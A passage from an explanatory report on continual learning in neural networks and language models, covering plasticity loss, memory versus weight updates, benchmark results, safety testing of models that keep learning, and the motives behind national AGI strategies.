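3. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not disturb what the network can already do.
4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a while, since a unit with outgoing weights of zero also has a score of zero.

Continual backpropagation replaces units only rarely. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, it replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates, which was enough to remove the handicap completely. It also kept the picture-pair networks learning over 5,000 tasks and, with a small penalty on large weights, kept the ant on the unchanging floor improving for all 50 million steps.

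Dohare and colleagues' own results cast some doubt on their conclusion that sustained learning requires a random ingredient. A penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, also kept the picture-pair networks improving over at least 5,000 tasks, although continual backpropagation did better. In the ant experiment, the penalty alone left the weights so small that the robot could not settle into a good way of walking.

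### How well the remedy has held up

Later work has confirmed the problem more clearly than this solution. Künzel, Jaziri and Ramesh (2025), in *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks*, matched or beat the best existing methods on the same picture-pair tasks with less computing. They changed how units respond to their inputs, to keep them from going dormant, and made smaller updates to the early layers. Random replacement is therefore only one way to solve that benchmark.

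Continual backpropagation also helps less in some other settings. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that, on a set of simulated control tasks, it generally did no better than the algorithm it was meant to improve. This is probably because those networks could still learn new things well enough but had trouble keeping what they had learned. In the four-legged robot, however, a modified version sometimes improved adaptation and sped up recovery. So did layer normalisation, a technique that keeps the values inside a network within a steady range, although Dohare and colleagues had found that normalisation tended to make the loss of plasticity worse.

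Meinert and colleagues point out a more basic limit of continual backpropagation. It ranks units by how useful they are now, so it doesn't protect abilities the system hasn't used lately. A network that spent a year on invoices could lose the units it needs for X-rays. The group also notes that the picture experiments reset or extended the network's output layer when the task changed, which is help a system in continuous use would not get.

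### When variety stops helping

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether an agent becomes more general. In Banyan, a simulated grid world, an agent has to make a goal object by finding, combining and transforming other objects in the right order. It can see which object to make, but has to learn the recipe. The researchers trained the agent on ten collections of tasks in turn and varied how many room layouts and recipe structures each collection contained.

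With 16 layouts and 16 structures, the agent's success rate at the end of each collection rose from 0.69 on the first collection to 0.94 on the tenth. The agent became more general on a small scale, because experience with earlier recipes helped it master new ones.

With 256 of each, giving 65,536 combinations per collection, the agent began every new collection about as well as it had finished the previous one, which is excellent transfer. But it then hardly improved, reaching a success rate of 0.79 on the third collection and 0.81 on the tenth. Meanwhile, its success rate on the first collection rose from 0.77 to 0.93 without further practice on it. Seth and colleagues infer that the updates kept refining what all the collections had in common, at the expense of what was particular to each new one.

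The researchers tried continual backpropagation, replay, a separate output layer for each collection, larger networks and a transformer, the type of network behind language models. None of these removed the plateau, which also appeared in a very different physics-based simulation. Larger collections contain more to learn, which may explain some of the lower scores, but probably not the lack of improvement from one collection to the next. The researchers tested the remedies one at a time, usually with only three runs per setting, and their networks were tiny compared with today's language models. They accept that a combination of remedies or a vastly larger network might behave differently.

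Varied training made the Adaptive Agent adapt quickly with frozen weights, but in Banyan, too much variety slowed further learning when the weights kept changing. If the same is true of larger systems, the training that best produces a general system may prepare it poorly for becoming more general during use.

In their October 2026 paper on the whole field, Meinert and colleagues find progress on separate parts of the problem. A method called CLEAR kept its earlier skills by mixing new experience with replayed old experience, and it learned a new test task about as fast late in training as early on, though only within a small family of tasks. PT-DQN, which splits what it learns into a slow, lasting part and a fast, temporary one, coped with changing rewards in a single run without task labels or restarts. LiSP kept simulated robots running without restarts while their target speed changed,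 but it began with a prepared dataset and a known reward function. Meinert and colleagues know of no evaluation that shows all their desired properties in one agent, so the field does not yet have an example of open-ended learning that others could scale up.

### What language models inherited

Someone who accepts all these limits can still argue, as Minsky did, that narrow results can supply parts for broader systems. The best modern example of such a part is reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train language models.

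Part of this descent is direct. OpenAI introduced PPO in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Dohare and colleagues note that people have since used the same algorithm for robotics, strategy games and aligning language models with human feedback. This traceable link between the early work and later systems supports reading "step" as a cause.

The connection with AlphaZero is much looser. In the usual form of training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to score well with the second. This involves neither self-play nor a search through possible moves. A newer kind of training rewards correct answers that a computer can check, such as the result of a calculation or a program that passes its tests. It is closer to AlphaZero in that the score is as definite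 as the result of a chess game.

Reinforcement learning may also help with continual learning. Hou and colleagues report that language models forget noticeably less when they learn from their own outputs through reinforcement learning than when they train on examples from elsewhere, which tend to pull them further from their earlier behaviour. Some forgetting remains. OpenAI reduced it in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by mixing updates from the original training into the reinforcement learning, a method similar to replay.

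But language models inherited a learning rule, not the skills of any game player, and developers normally stop using that rule before release. This link is therefore a good argument for research on reinforcement learning but a weak one for algorithms that adapt in use. PPO helped make chatbots useful, but it also left the simulated ant unable to walk when its training went on too long.

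## Whether language models need to keep learning after training

The most contested part of the claim about adaptive algorithms is now whether a language model could become generally intelligent with its weights frozen after release, or would need to keep learning while in use.

People disagree about whether a system must keep what it learns while it works. Those who think it must also disagree about whether the learning has to be stored in the weights or can be stored in notes that the system reads before each task. If notes are enough, the adaptive part of an AGI could be little more than a well-maintained file, and research on algorithms that rewrite their own weights would matter much less.

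### What a released model keeps

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) write in *Learning on the Job* that an agent with frozen weights may solve a difficult customer request today, but it starts from scratch when the same request arrives tomorrow. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, a 2026 opinion article, adds that the documents people show a model and the preferences they ask it to remember do not change its weights. A chatbot that greets a returning user by name is reading the name from its input.

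Long inputs work well within a single session, and written memory can carry information to the next one. But *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) shows that if a memory only adds notes, the text an agent must read grows in proportion to the number of problems it has solved. This takes more computation and can make the agent's answers worse. If each problem adds a 200-word note, then after 1,000 problems the agent has to read 200,000 words before it starts the next one. Software that selects the ten most relevant notes keeps the reading to 2,000 words but may miss a useful one.

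Developers can also retrain a model and release a new version, which helps with knowledge that many customers need, such as a new programming language. But an accounting firm that spent six months correcting its agent's work benefits little, because the new version reflects those corrections only if the developer collects them and trains on them.

### The case for learning on the job

The best-known argument that this is not enough comes from the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who called continual learning a "huge bottleneck" in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools from language models to help produce his podcast. He concluded that large companies were not using the models to transform their work because it was hard to get normal humanlike labour out of them, not because their managers were too conservative. He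 compared a model with a new editor, whose first attempts may be worse than the model's. After six months of feedback, the editor knows what the audience likes, while the model is no better than when it started.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that laboratories were paying for training environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn such things by themselves on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't, since people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might ever need.

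Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, goes further. In "Era of Experience", a 2025 essay with David Silver, he argued for systems that learn from their own experience. He has since started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build them. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's introduction to an interview with the two founders, they hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it has to keep updating. Sutton puts language models at about a quarter of intelligence. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but that method has had mixed results so far.

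Arvind Jain, the chief executive of Glean, which sells AI systems to companies, makes a similar complaint from the customer's side. Kesslen reports in *AI agents still act like ‘Day 1 employees,’ Glean CEO says* that Jain thinks agents behave like new employees even when they have the right data, and that nobody is close to replacing experienced workers. Jain and Sutton both have something to sell that would fix the problem they describe, though that doesn't make them wrong.

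Hou and colleagues also write that the path to AGI lies in systems that keep improving after deployment, not only in stronger static models. But they say a system can improve through its memories and libraries of saved programs, so their position doesn't require the weights to change.

The employee comparison is persuasive because it combines two kinds of learning. Some of what the editor learns in six months would fit in a note, such as "this guest's name has two Ls" or "never cut the opening joke". The editor also develops a sense of which moments in a three-hour conversation are worth keeping, which few editors could write down. A frozen model with a memory should be able to store and use such notes. The dispute is over whether it could acquire the editor's judgement without changing its weights.

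### The case for a frozen model with good notes

According to khushalm20's *do we need models to be continuous learners?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert answered Patel with a comparison to a Boeing 747. An airliner flies without copying a bird, so an AI system might do an employee's job without learning the way an employee does. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI must copy people, but it doesn't show that a model can do the whole job without learning after training; experiments would have to show that. Zvi Mowshowitz also replied at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, and was less sceptical than Patel on many of the same points.

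Tablan and colleagues give the strongest current version of the reply. They claim that ordinary feedback is enough for a frozen model with an external memory to learn continually. They tested this on simulated customer service for a bank. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up rules in about 700 policy documents, and changes records in a database. It succeeds if the final database is exactly right. Each agent attempted each of the 97 tasks four times.

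The control was the same agent with the same documents but no memory. After each conversation, a second agent was told only whether it had succeeded, and it wrote itself a rule for next time. A third agent also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With Mistral Large, an open model, the agent told only the outcome succeeded 1.6 times as often as the control, and the agent given corrections succeeded 2.6 times as often. The agent given corrections also solved, at least once, 22 of the 84 tasks that the control never solved. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

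The notes also worked for a different model. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points when it read the notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude's rose by 6.6 points when it read Mistral's notes. This is an advantage of written memory, because weight changes cannot be transferred between models from different companies like this.

The experiment is much weaker evidence for learning a job, because the agents met the same 97 tasks repeatedly. An agent that had received the right answer to a task could succeed next time by following its note. On the first attempt at each task, the agents with memory did no better than the control, which suggests that lessons from one task helped little with the others. Real feedback is also less reliable than the experiment's database checks, which were always correct. The three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory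 system they tested, though they released their data and software.

### New problems in a familiar setting

A better test would give an agent new problems that share something it can learn. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six sets of such problems, each checked by experts in the subject. In one set, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores better the fewer it uses, so what it learns on early questions should save it queries on later ones. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

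Asawa and colleagues ran every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on each problem. The second run is the frozen control. They report the difference as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum score is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The highest gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of its work left in the input. Systems with more elaborate memory management mostly did worse. One of them, ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more than any other system.

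Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in the input beats dedicated memory systems. Their figures mostly support this, but with GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 had a gain of 20.2%, against 20.1% for the full history. The full history still scored higher overall in that comparison, and the margins of error overlap.

Systems formed a belief early and held on to it after feedback showed it was wrong. Some gained almost nothing when the setting changed, which means their improvement came from repeated practice in one version of the task and did not carry over to the next. On a set of problems about disease studies, no system learned much, although the experts thought the pattern was learnable. Gains did carry over to new problems in the same setting, most clearly in sales forecasting and in identifying which radio channels were in use. The benchmark did not test whether experience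 in one setting helps in another.

The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. For some problems, nobody knows what a perfect learner would score, so 25.4% may understate what the best system achieved. Asawa and colleagues' results show that current memory is a poor substitute for an employee's experience, but they tested no method that changes the weights, so they can't show that doing so would work better.

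### Writing new knowledge into the weights

In SEAL (self-adapting language models), a June 2025 method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a model writes its own training notes and then updates its weights by training on them. Mint reports that a small model with a billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in a test set with its weights frozen, and over 70% with SEAL. In a separate test, a larger model's notes were better training material than notes written by GPT-4.1. The puzzle result doesn't show whether the model improved at other tasks, or what would happen after twenty rounds of training instead of one.

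O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured what happens after a model is trained on twenty facts. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on one fact at a time, using invented facts that no model could already know. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In tests, the model had to use the facts as well as repeat them, for example by judging whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

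They compared several ways of teaching. The simplest repeats the same statement. Another trains the model on 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences. In distillation, a copy of the model that has the fact in its prompt acts as a teacher, and training moves the model's answers toward the teacher's. The text of those answers can come from the teacher (off-policy) or from the model being trained (on-policy). After the twentieth fact, the researchers asked about the first nineteen:

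| How the model learned each fact | Questions about earlier facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, two versions | 27% and 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

On-policy distillation caused less forgetting than off-policy distillation, as its supporters would expect, but plain training on varied examples did better than both. Even with the best method, the model lost more than half of the answers after only twenty facts. The original model answered 91% of questions correctly when the relevant fact was in its prompt, though under more lenient marking. For single facts, adding the fact to the prompt is still far more reliable than changing the weights.

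How well the model retained a fact depended on how it learned later ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught it one fact and then ten more. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised accuracy on the first by 37.6 percentage points, while using varied examples for the first fact itself made no clear difference. This would be awkward in a product that learned from many users, because its memory of what one user taught it would depend on how others taught it afterward.

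The forgotten facts had not disappeared completely. When a model had learned a fact from repeated statements but could no longer answer any question about it, the fact's sentence typically kept 69% of the likelihood it had gained in training. Better methods might recover this knowledge, which gives some support to Sutton's optimism about forgetting.

O'Neill and colleagues used controls throughout, including the untouched original model. They measured transfer only from a fact to its consequences, such as the container of liquid nitrogen. Their main model was small. A much larger one might forget less, although Hou and colleagues cite research in which forgetting got worse as models grew from one billion to seven billion parameters.

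### When the weights have to change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) directly compares changing a model's weights with changing its instructions. It tests eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B, giving each method the same amount of computing within a test, and compares the results with those of the model before any update. The tests cover four kinds of change: new subjects, changed facts, slow shifts in trends, and changes that an agent's own actions make to its surroundings.

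| Kind of change | Rewriting the model's instructions | Training the weights |
|---|---|---|
| New subjects: using tools, then finance, then biology | One method improved by almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology | Self-distillation, in which the earlier version of the model acts as teacher, ended at or above its starting score in all three |
| Facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 | Largest gains on changed facts, but scores on unchanged facts fell, in one case from 0.32 to 0.26 | Reinforcement learning improved changed facts a little without that cost. Self-distillation halved the score on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
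| Whether a share price rises after a company's annual report, 2015 to 2020 | Got worse on later years | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years. Reinforcement learning got worse |
| Chains of actions in an email program | A playbook raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, using a larger model | Training on a stronger model's work raised success from 0 to 40% |

The paper concludes that rewriting instructions is not enough for most kinds of change, and that each kind needs a different sort of update. The evidence for changing the weights is strongest for new subjects, where self-distillation accumulated skills that the rewritten instructions lost. Learning new subjects is also the kind of change closest to generality.

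The evidence on the other kinds of change is weaker. On share prices, self-distillation reached 62% accuracy on years it had not trained on, but stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, on years it had trained on. A model that had learned a lasting pattern should have improved on both. Only one later year was left to test by the end of the sequence, so the 62% may reflect that year more than the method. A method called Cartridges, which freezes the model and trains a small extra component for each year, stayed between 55% and 58% on both past and future years.

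Most companies would simply look up changed facts in a database, but none of the eight methods does this, so the experiment can't show that a model's weights have to be updated when Wikipedia changes. In the email test, the playbook and the training used models of different sizes, so the results are weak evidence of which is better. Success fell close to zero with both on chains of ten steps.

The tests also included a form of test-time training that adjusts the weights for each input and then restores them. It performed much like the unchanged model, averaging 46.9% on share prices.

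The four experiments on small or mid-sized models all suggest that changing the weights can build a skill that instructions don't capture, at least for a few subjects in a row, but is still an unreliable way to store facts. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might behave differently, according to the study.

### What long tasks show

Models that stop learning after training have become able to do much longer pieces of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon. A horizon of one hour means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on mostly software tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling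 roughly every 3.6 months.

Twenty-seven hours of skilled work is more than three working days. This progress would be hard to explain if long, complicated work required lasting changes to the weights, since the models' developers are not known to have made any during use. Patel's dilemma also looks less convincing than it did in December 2025, because laboratories kept preparing models in advance and the models kept improving at work that nobody had trained them on in detail.

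But the models must still adapt during a 27-hour task. An agent that repairs a large program has to find out how the program is organised, try a change, read the error message and try something else. What it learns stays in its input or in files it writes. On ARC-AGI-3, models scored far higher when the software preserved their reasoning from one move to the next, so adaptation within a task clearly matters. METR's result is best read as evidence that models with frozen weights can accomplish a lot through this kind of adaptation, not that adaptation is unnecessary. The time horizon alone can't distinguish between these two interpretations. A control would need to erase the same agent's notes and history every hour.

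METR's tasks also leave out much of what the dispute is about. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, to be fair to both people and machines. Most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with a particular project. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Patel and Jain complain that agents work like new employees, and a high score is consistent with that complaint because the test compares agents with new employees.

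Results from inside a company are lower than benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. A model with a 27-hour time horizon would be expected to do much better. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that automatically graded benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

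A lack of lasting learning could explain part of this gap, since OpenAI's researchers know their own systems from months of work and an agent has to learn them again each time. But it is probably not the only cause, because success rates vary widely between kinds of work that both depend on knowing those systems. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and only 25% in writing code for running models. Their success rate on tasks of two to four hours had also doubled from 23% since March, probably because of newer models and better software around them. If this improvement continues, the gap may close without lasting learning.

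Models' other weak point is judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The report's explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply to something like choosing a research direction. A supporter of lasting learning might say instead that judgement, like an editor's, grows with experience. But if the report is right, learning on the job would run into the same difficulty, because an agent that can't tell whether its research direction was good has little to learn from.

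Lasting learning may be necessary for some of the remaining work, but the failures of frozen models don't yet show which part. The most direct test would be to give two copies of an agent the same job in one company for six months, with both keeping notes but only one updating its weights. If the copy that updated its weights did better on new tasks that the notes did not cover, it would have gained something from those updates that it could not get from keeping notes.

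How much this matters for AGI depends on the definition. A frozen model with a large store of notes could meet an economic definition and still lack one of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues require. Patel expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as progress, but he expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. He compared this gradual progress to that of in-context learning, which has been improving since it appeared with GPT-3.

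### A model that changes after its safety tests

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, but the results apply only to the weights they tested. Mint's article points out that a model that keeps changing its weights could become very different from the one that passed. Its example is a model that a law firm trains continuously on the firm's own advice. The model would get better at finding what the law permits, but it could also become exceptionally good at finding loopholes for criminals.

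The article also raises a problem for regulators, who use the computing power spent on training and the number of parameters as rough guides to a model's abilities. A small model that kept learning could become more capable than either measure suggests. SEAL's jump from 0 to 70% shows how fast a small model can improve, but only on one set of puzzles, which is far from a dangerous general ability.

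Ordinary updates can unintentionally weaken safety training. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark, TRACE, in which training a model on a sequence of new tasks eroded its general ability, its ability to follow instructions and its safety behaviour. This is another case of catastrophic forgetting. A model can lose a rule about refusing to help with weapons in the same way that it loses old facts while learning new ones.

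*In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats the loss of certification as the main drawback of learning after release, ahead of computing time. A released model's benchmark results, security tests, customer checks and any formal approval all apply to one exact file. The paper proposes updates that leave this file unchanged, which would help with records and with software that depends on the file. But the updates are meant to change the model's answers, and if they do, the old safety tests no longer describe the model, even though the file is the same.

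Keeping the weights frozen doesn't remove the problem either. A model that reads its own notes can behave differently from the same model with an empty memory, and developers usually can't test every set of notes that customers will produce. Tablan and colleagues cite research by Zahn and Chana in which shortening a model's memory with software removed 60% of its facts and silently dropped some of the rules for the model's behavior. Tablan and colleagues' own system filters new notes for malicious content and lets the agent save them only after a conversation ends, so that a confident mistake halfway through doesn't become a rule.

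A developer who wanted to release a model that learns in use would therefore have to test the learning process as well as the starting model. The developer could let copies of the model learn for a simulated month from ordinary users, careless users and users trying to corrupt them, and then repeat the safety tests on every copy.

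## Why governments make such claims, and how to check them

A government may put AGI or self-learning into a national strategy for many reasons besides a belief that adaptive algorithms lead to AGI. A motive doesn't make a claim false. For example, a bank that would profit from AGI research may still be right about it. But motives help a reader judge how carefully the drafters checked the claim, and whether they would have wanted targets they could fail to meet.

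A documented reason here is one that officials or drafters gave themselves, and an inferred reason is one that only fits the facts. Most documented reasons concern AI in general, so explanations of why Russia's drafters included AGI in particular are largely inferred.

### Money, dependence and standing

Governments' wish to justify research money is documented. In the 2019 decree, Russia's president ordered the government to set aside funds for the strategy in its draft budgets for 2020 to 2030. Bendett (2019) reported in *Sneak Preview* that the draft strategy called for state funding for research centres, laboratories and training. In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026), a policy adviser in Europe said the aim was partly to create "a political mandate for action".

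The Russian budget gives little support to the inference that drafters mention AGI to attract more money. Daryo (2024) reported plans to spend nearly 146 billion rubles ($1.6 billion) on AI by 2030, with slightly over 33 billion rubles coming from the federal budget. The plan covers four areas: advanced methods, language and speech, computer vision, and decision support. Work on AGI probably belongs to the first, so it can account for only part of the total.

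Paragraphs 16 to 18 of Russia's 2019 strategy show a fear of dependence on foreign technology. The government accused the few leaders of the world AI market of building barriers against competitors, called the strategy necessary for technological independence, and forecast that Russia would fall behind economically without competitive AI. Putin later warned against a Western monopoly, as GZERO Media reported, and the 2024 amendments cited restrictions on access to AI by "unfriendly" countries, according to TASS. But this fear is a reason to build any kind of AI, because a country that relies on foreign translation software is dependent even if the software is narrow and never changes.

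National standing is another documented motive, since paragraph 23 makes leading positions in AI a goal. Belikova writes in *Towards the development of "strong" artificial intelligence in Russia and abroad* that strong AI will give undeniable advantages to whoever develops it first. The idea might also appeal to a country that is behind. In *The task of creating an Artificial General Intelligence and the problem of consciousness*, the philosopher David Dubrovsky (2021) argues that Russia lags so far in the established branches of AI that catching up there is pointless, and that it needs a breakthrough to a new level.

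By Dubrovsky's argument, AGI is more attractive the further behind a country is, but being behind doesn't make a breakthrough more likely. He does give some reasons for confidence, such as Russia's strong school of mathematics. He wrote two years after the strategy, so we can only infer that its drafters thought the same way.

### Sberbank's part in the Russian draft

In May 2019 Putin ordered Sberbank, the country's largest bank, to put together proposals for speeding up AI development, according to Bendett. He received the bank's draft that summer. Nikolai Markotkin and Elena Chernenko, in the Carnegie Moscow Center's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, name the bank's president, German Gref, as one of the strategy's driving forces. They call the strategy largely corporate, with the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group and the oil company Gazprom Neft also taking part.

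Sberbank kept its influence after the drafting. Russia's Ministry of Economic Development, in *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), announced that the bank would prepare a road map for AI and that Gref would co-chair the government's AI subcommittee. Planned spending under the road map was 244 billion rubles through 2024, including 112 billion from Sberbank and 91 billion from the federal budget. Since Sberbank planned to spend more than the federal budget, it was not simply after public money, but it sells AI products and would benefit from publicly funded research, data and trained staff. According to the President of Russia's website, Gref accompanied Putin to a display of Sber's AI products before Putin's December 2024 speech on reasoning and strong AI.

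Paragraphs 54 and 56 provide for an association of AI developers and scientific organisations to help the government draw up the indicators it will use to measure success, the method of calculating them and the target values. The association's members know the field well, but they have little reason to propose a test that their own systems might fail.

Sberbank may have been responsible for the passages on AGI, but this is an inference. Dubrovsky credits the bank with the leading role in organising AGI research in Russia, but Bendett's summary of the draft covers science, data, education and healthcare and does not mention AGI. Bendett also reports that researchers at the Russian Academy of Sciences called the draft's definition of AI incorrect.

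### Borrowed definitions, social need and sincere belief

Governments sometimes take explanations of AI from consultancies. India's 2018 AI strategy, for example, credits one of its figures to the consulting firm Accenture. Relying on consultancies may encourage loose language, because a firm that sells AI projects benefits from a broad definition of AI. But it does little to explain claims about AGI, and India's strategy called AGI a long way off.

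Social need is a documented motive for China, whose State Council named population ageing among the country's challenges when it described what AI could do for society. For Japan, this motive is an inference, because the Cabinet Office gives no social reason in its list of targets for learning robots. But an ageing country has an obvious use for machines that can help people dress. Social need explains the interest in adaptability better than money or prestige does, because homes differ and a care robot has to work in all of them. However, the need for adaptable robots doesn't show that better adaptation leads to general intelligence.

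There is also evidence that such claims reflect sincere scientific judgement. Dubrovsky quotes at length from a 2021 Russian book on strong AI, with a preface by Gref. The book lists three weaknesses of existing AI. The first is that no system can teach itself to work in substantially new conditions, and the others are that systems still need human operators and that each handles a separate function, such as vision or language. Wang's definition is among those the book prefers, and it provides an honest reason to treat adaptability as a route to AGI.

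Dubrovsky also took part in expert discussions of Sberbank's AGI project, where some prominent specialists argued that improving existing methods would be enough, so the bank heard from people who disagreed. Since the book came out in 2021, it is only indirect evidence of what the drafters believed in 2019. Paragraph 9 of the strategy warns that AGI could have negative consequences, which a purely promotional text would probably have left out.

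### How a strategy can help bring about what it describes

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, studied official AI documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They regard national strategies as a mixture of policy and storytelling. In all four countries they found much the same story, in which AI is coming whatever anyone does, a nation that fails to adopt it will lose to its rivals, and the future is uncertain enough to need strong leaders. They point out that these claims fit together badly, because leaders can't do much about a development that nobody can stop.

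Governments then support the story with money and rules. Universities open centres, companies hire staff, and the future the strategy describes becomes more likely because people are working toward it. Changing course also becomes harder, since jobs depend on the programme and politicians have staked their reputations on it. Bareis and Katzenbach call this "lock-in". They give the "apparently always imminent advent" of general AI as an example of a myth that is powerful whether or not it is true.

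This process can create the appearance of evidence. Suppose a government announces that adaptive algorithms lead to AGI and pays for ten institutes to study them. Ten years later the subject will have professors, conferences and graduates, and the announcement may look far-sighted. But a strategy can bring about only what people can decide to do, such as founding an institute for strong AI. A ministry can't decide that a program trained on invoices will learn to read X-rays faster.

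Bareis and Katzenbach interpret the strategies' texts and do not measure their effects. They also did not study Russia or Japan. Bucher and colleagues add more direct evidence of what drafters intended. They analysed 22 strategies from 21 European countries and interviewed three policy experts, and one of the researchers spent six months observing three drafting committees. They found that the texts repeatedly set hope beside fear. The Belgian strategy, for instance, moves from the promise of more time for family and creativity to the risk of falling behind. One adviser said that in one country the president had "imposed the rhetoric".

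The study shows that at least some drafters chose their wording to persuade the public as well as to guide officials. However, it included only three interviews, and the strategies date from 2017 to early 2020, before chatbots made general-purpose AI familiar to the public. It also measured emotional language, not readers' emotions.

### Why other governments left the claim out

The United States gave a scientific reason for its caution in 2019, when it judged that general AI was still far away. For most other governments, the reasons are inferred. Germany concentrated on AI for manufacturing, and a promise of AGI would have added little to a plan for better factory software. France concentrated on fields such as medicine and transport.

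Some drafters may also have wanted to avoid alarm. An adviser told Bucher and colleagues that media "hysteria" about AI had become unbearable, and the researchers describe the strategies as partly an attempt to calm it. Drafters with that aim would have had a good reason to leave out AGI, although the adviser did not give this explanation.

A government that promises AGI may later have to explain why it hasn't arrived. More ordinary goals are easier to meet. The British targets for AI in science listed by ЦСР «Северо-Запад» (2026), a Russian research centre, include a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research by 2030, and five development zones that should attract £28.2 billion of private investment and create more than 15,000 jobs. Anyone can check whether Britain has met these targets, but meeting them would not show that any algorithm had become more general.

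### Comparing goals with indicators

A reader can check a programme by writing down its goal and the indicators the government will use to judge its success. The reader can then ask whether each indicator could rise without progress toward the goal, and whether progress could occur without the indicator rising.

The table applies both questions to the research indicators in paragraph 33 of Russia's 2019 strategy, which were due by 2024, and to Japan's targets for 2030. The goal in each case is AI that adapts and becomes more general.

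| Indicator | How it could rise without more general AI | How it could miss more general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Russia: papers and citations | Researchers publish more about narrow tasks | A breakthrough adds only one paper |
| Russia: registered results, such as patents | Teams register more small inventions | The inventors release their method without registering it |
| Russia: applied solutions in use | More companies use narrow software | The new method is not yet ready for practical use |
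| Japan: over 90% of people feel comfortable with the robots | Designers make a simple robot look friendlier | A more adaptable robot is less predictable and makes people uneasy |
| Japan: a system that supports scientific discovery | Engineers automate one laboratory routine | The system becomes more general outside science |
| Japan: robots that work unattended in specific circumstances | Engineers choose an easier place to work | The robot learns new jobs but still needs someone nearby |

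**Russia.** The research centre at ITMO University that counts windows on buildings could improve all three Russian indicators by publishing its method, registering the software and selling it to a city council. The goal in the 2019 text was only a "significant increase", with target values left to a later action plan. According to Markotkin and Chernenko, the road map set a more precise target of raising the number of Russian papers at top AI conferences from 30 in 2018 to 500 in 2030. Russia could meet that target even if all the papers were about narrow systems.

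In paragraph 43, the drafters set a demanding target that an engineer could quickly test. It required Russia to develop microprocessors by 2024 that were as fast and energy-efficient as their foreign equivalents. The AGI goal in paragraph 30 has no comparable test.

Reports of delivery mostly describe activity. Russia's twelve research centres formed between 2021 and 2023, according to Osadchuk. The AI centre at HSE cites its staff's papers at leading conferences as evidence of its fundamental research, using a measure of output as proof of quality. On what appears to be a test version of Russia's national AI portal, the government's AI headquarters lists among its results an updated strategy, a new award, an index of "intellectual maturity" and a ranking of universities. None of these results shows that a system learned a wider range of tasks.

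According to TASS, the government also acknowledged shortages of computing capacity, skilled staff and innovative research when it amended the strategy in February 2024. The research indicators were due that same year. The government partly blamed foreign restrictions and changes in the market since 2022.

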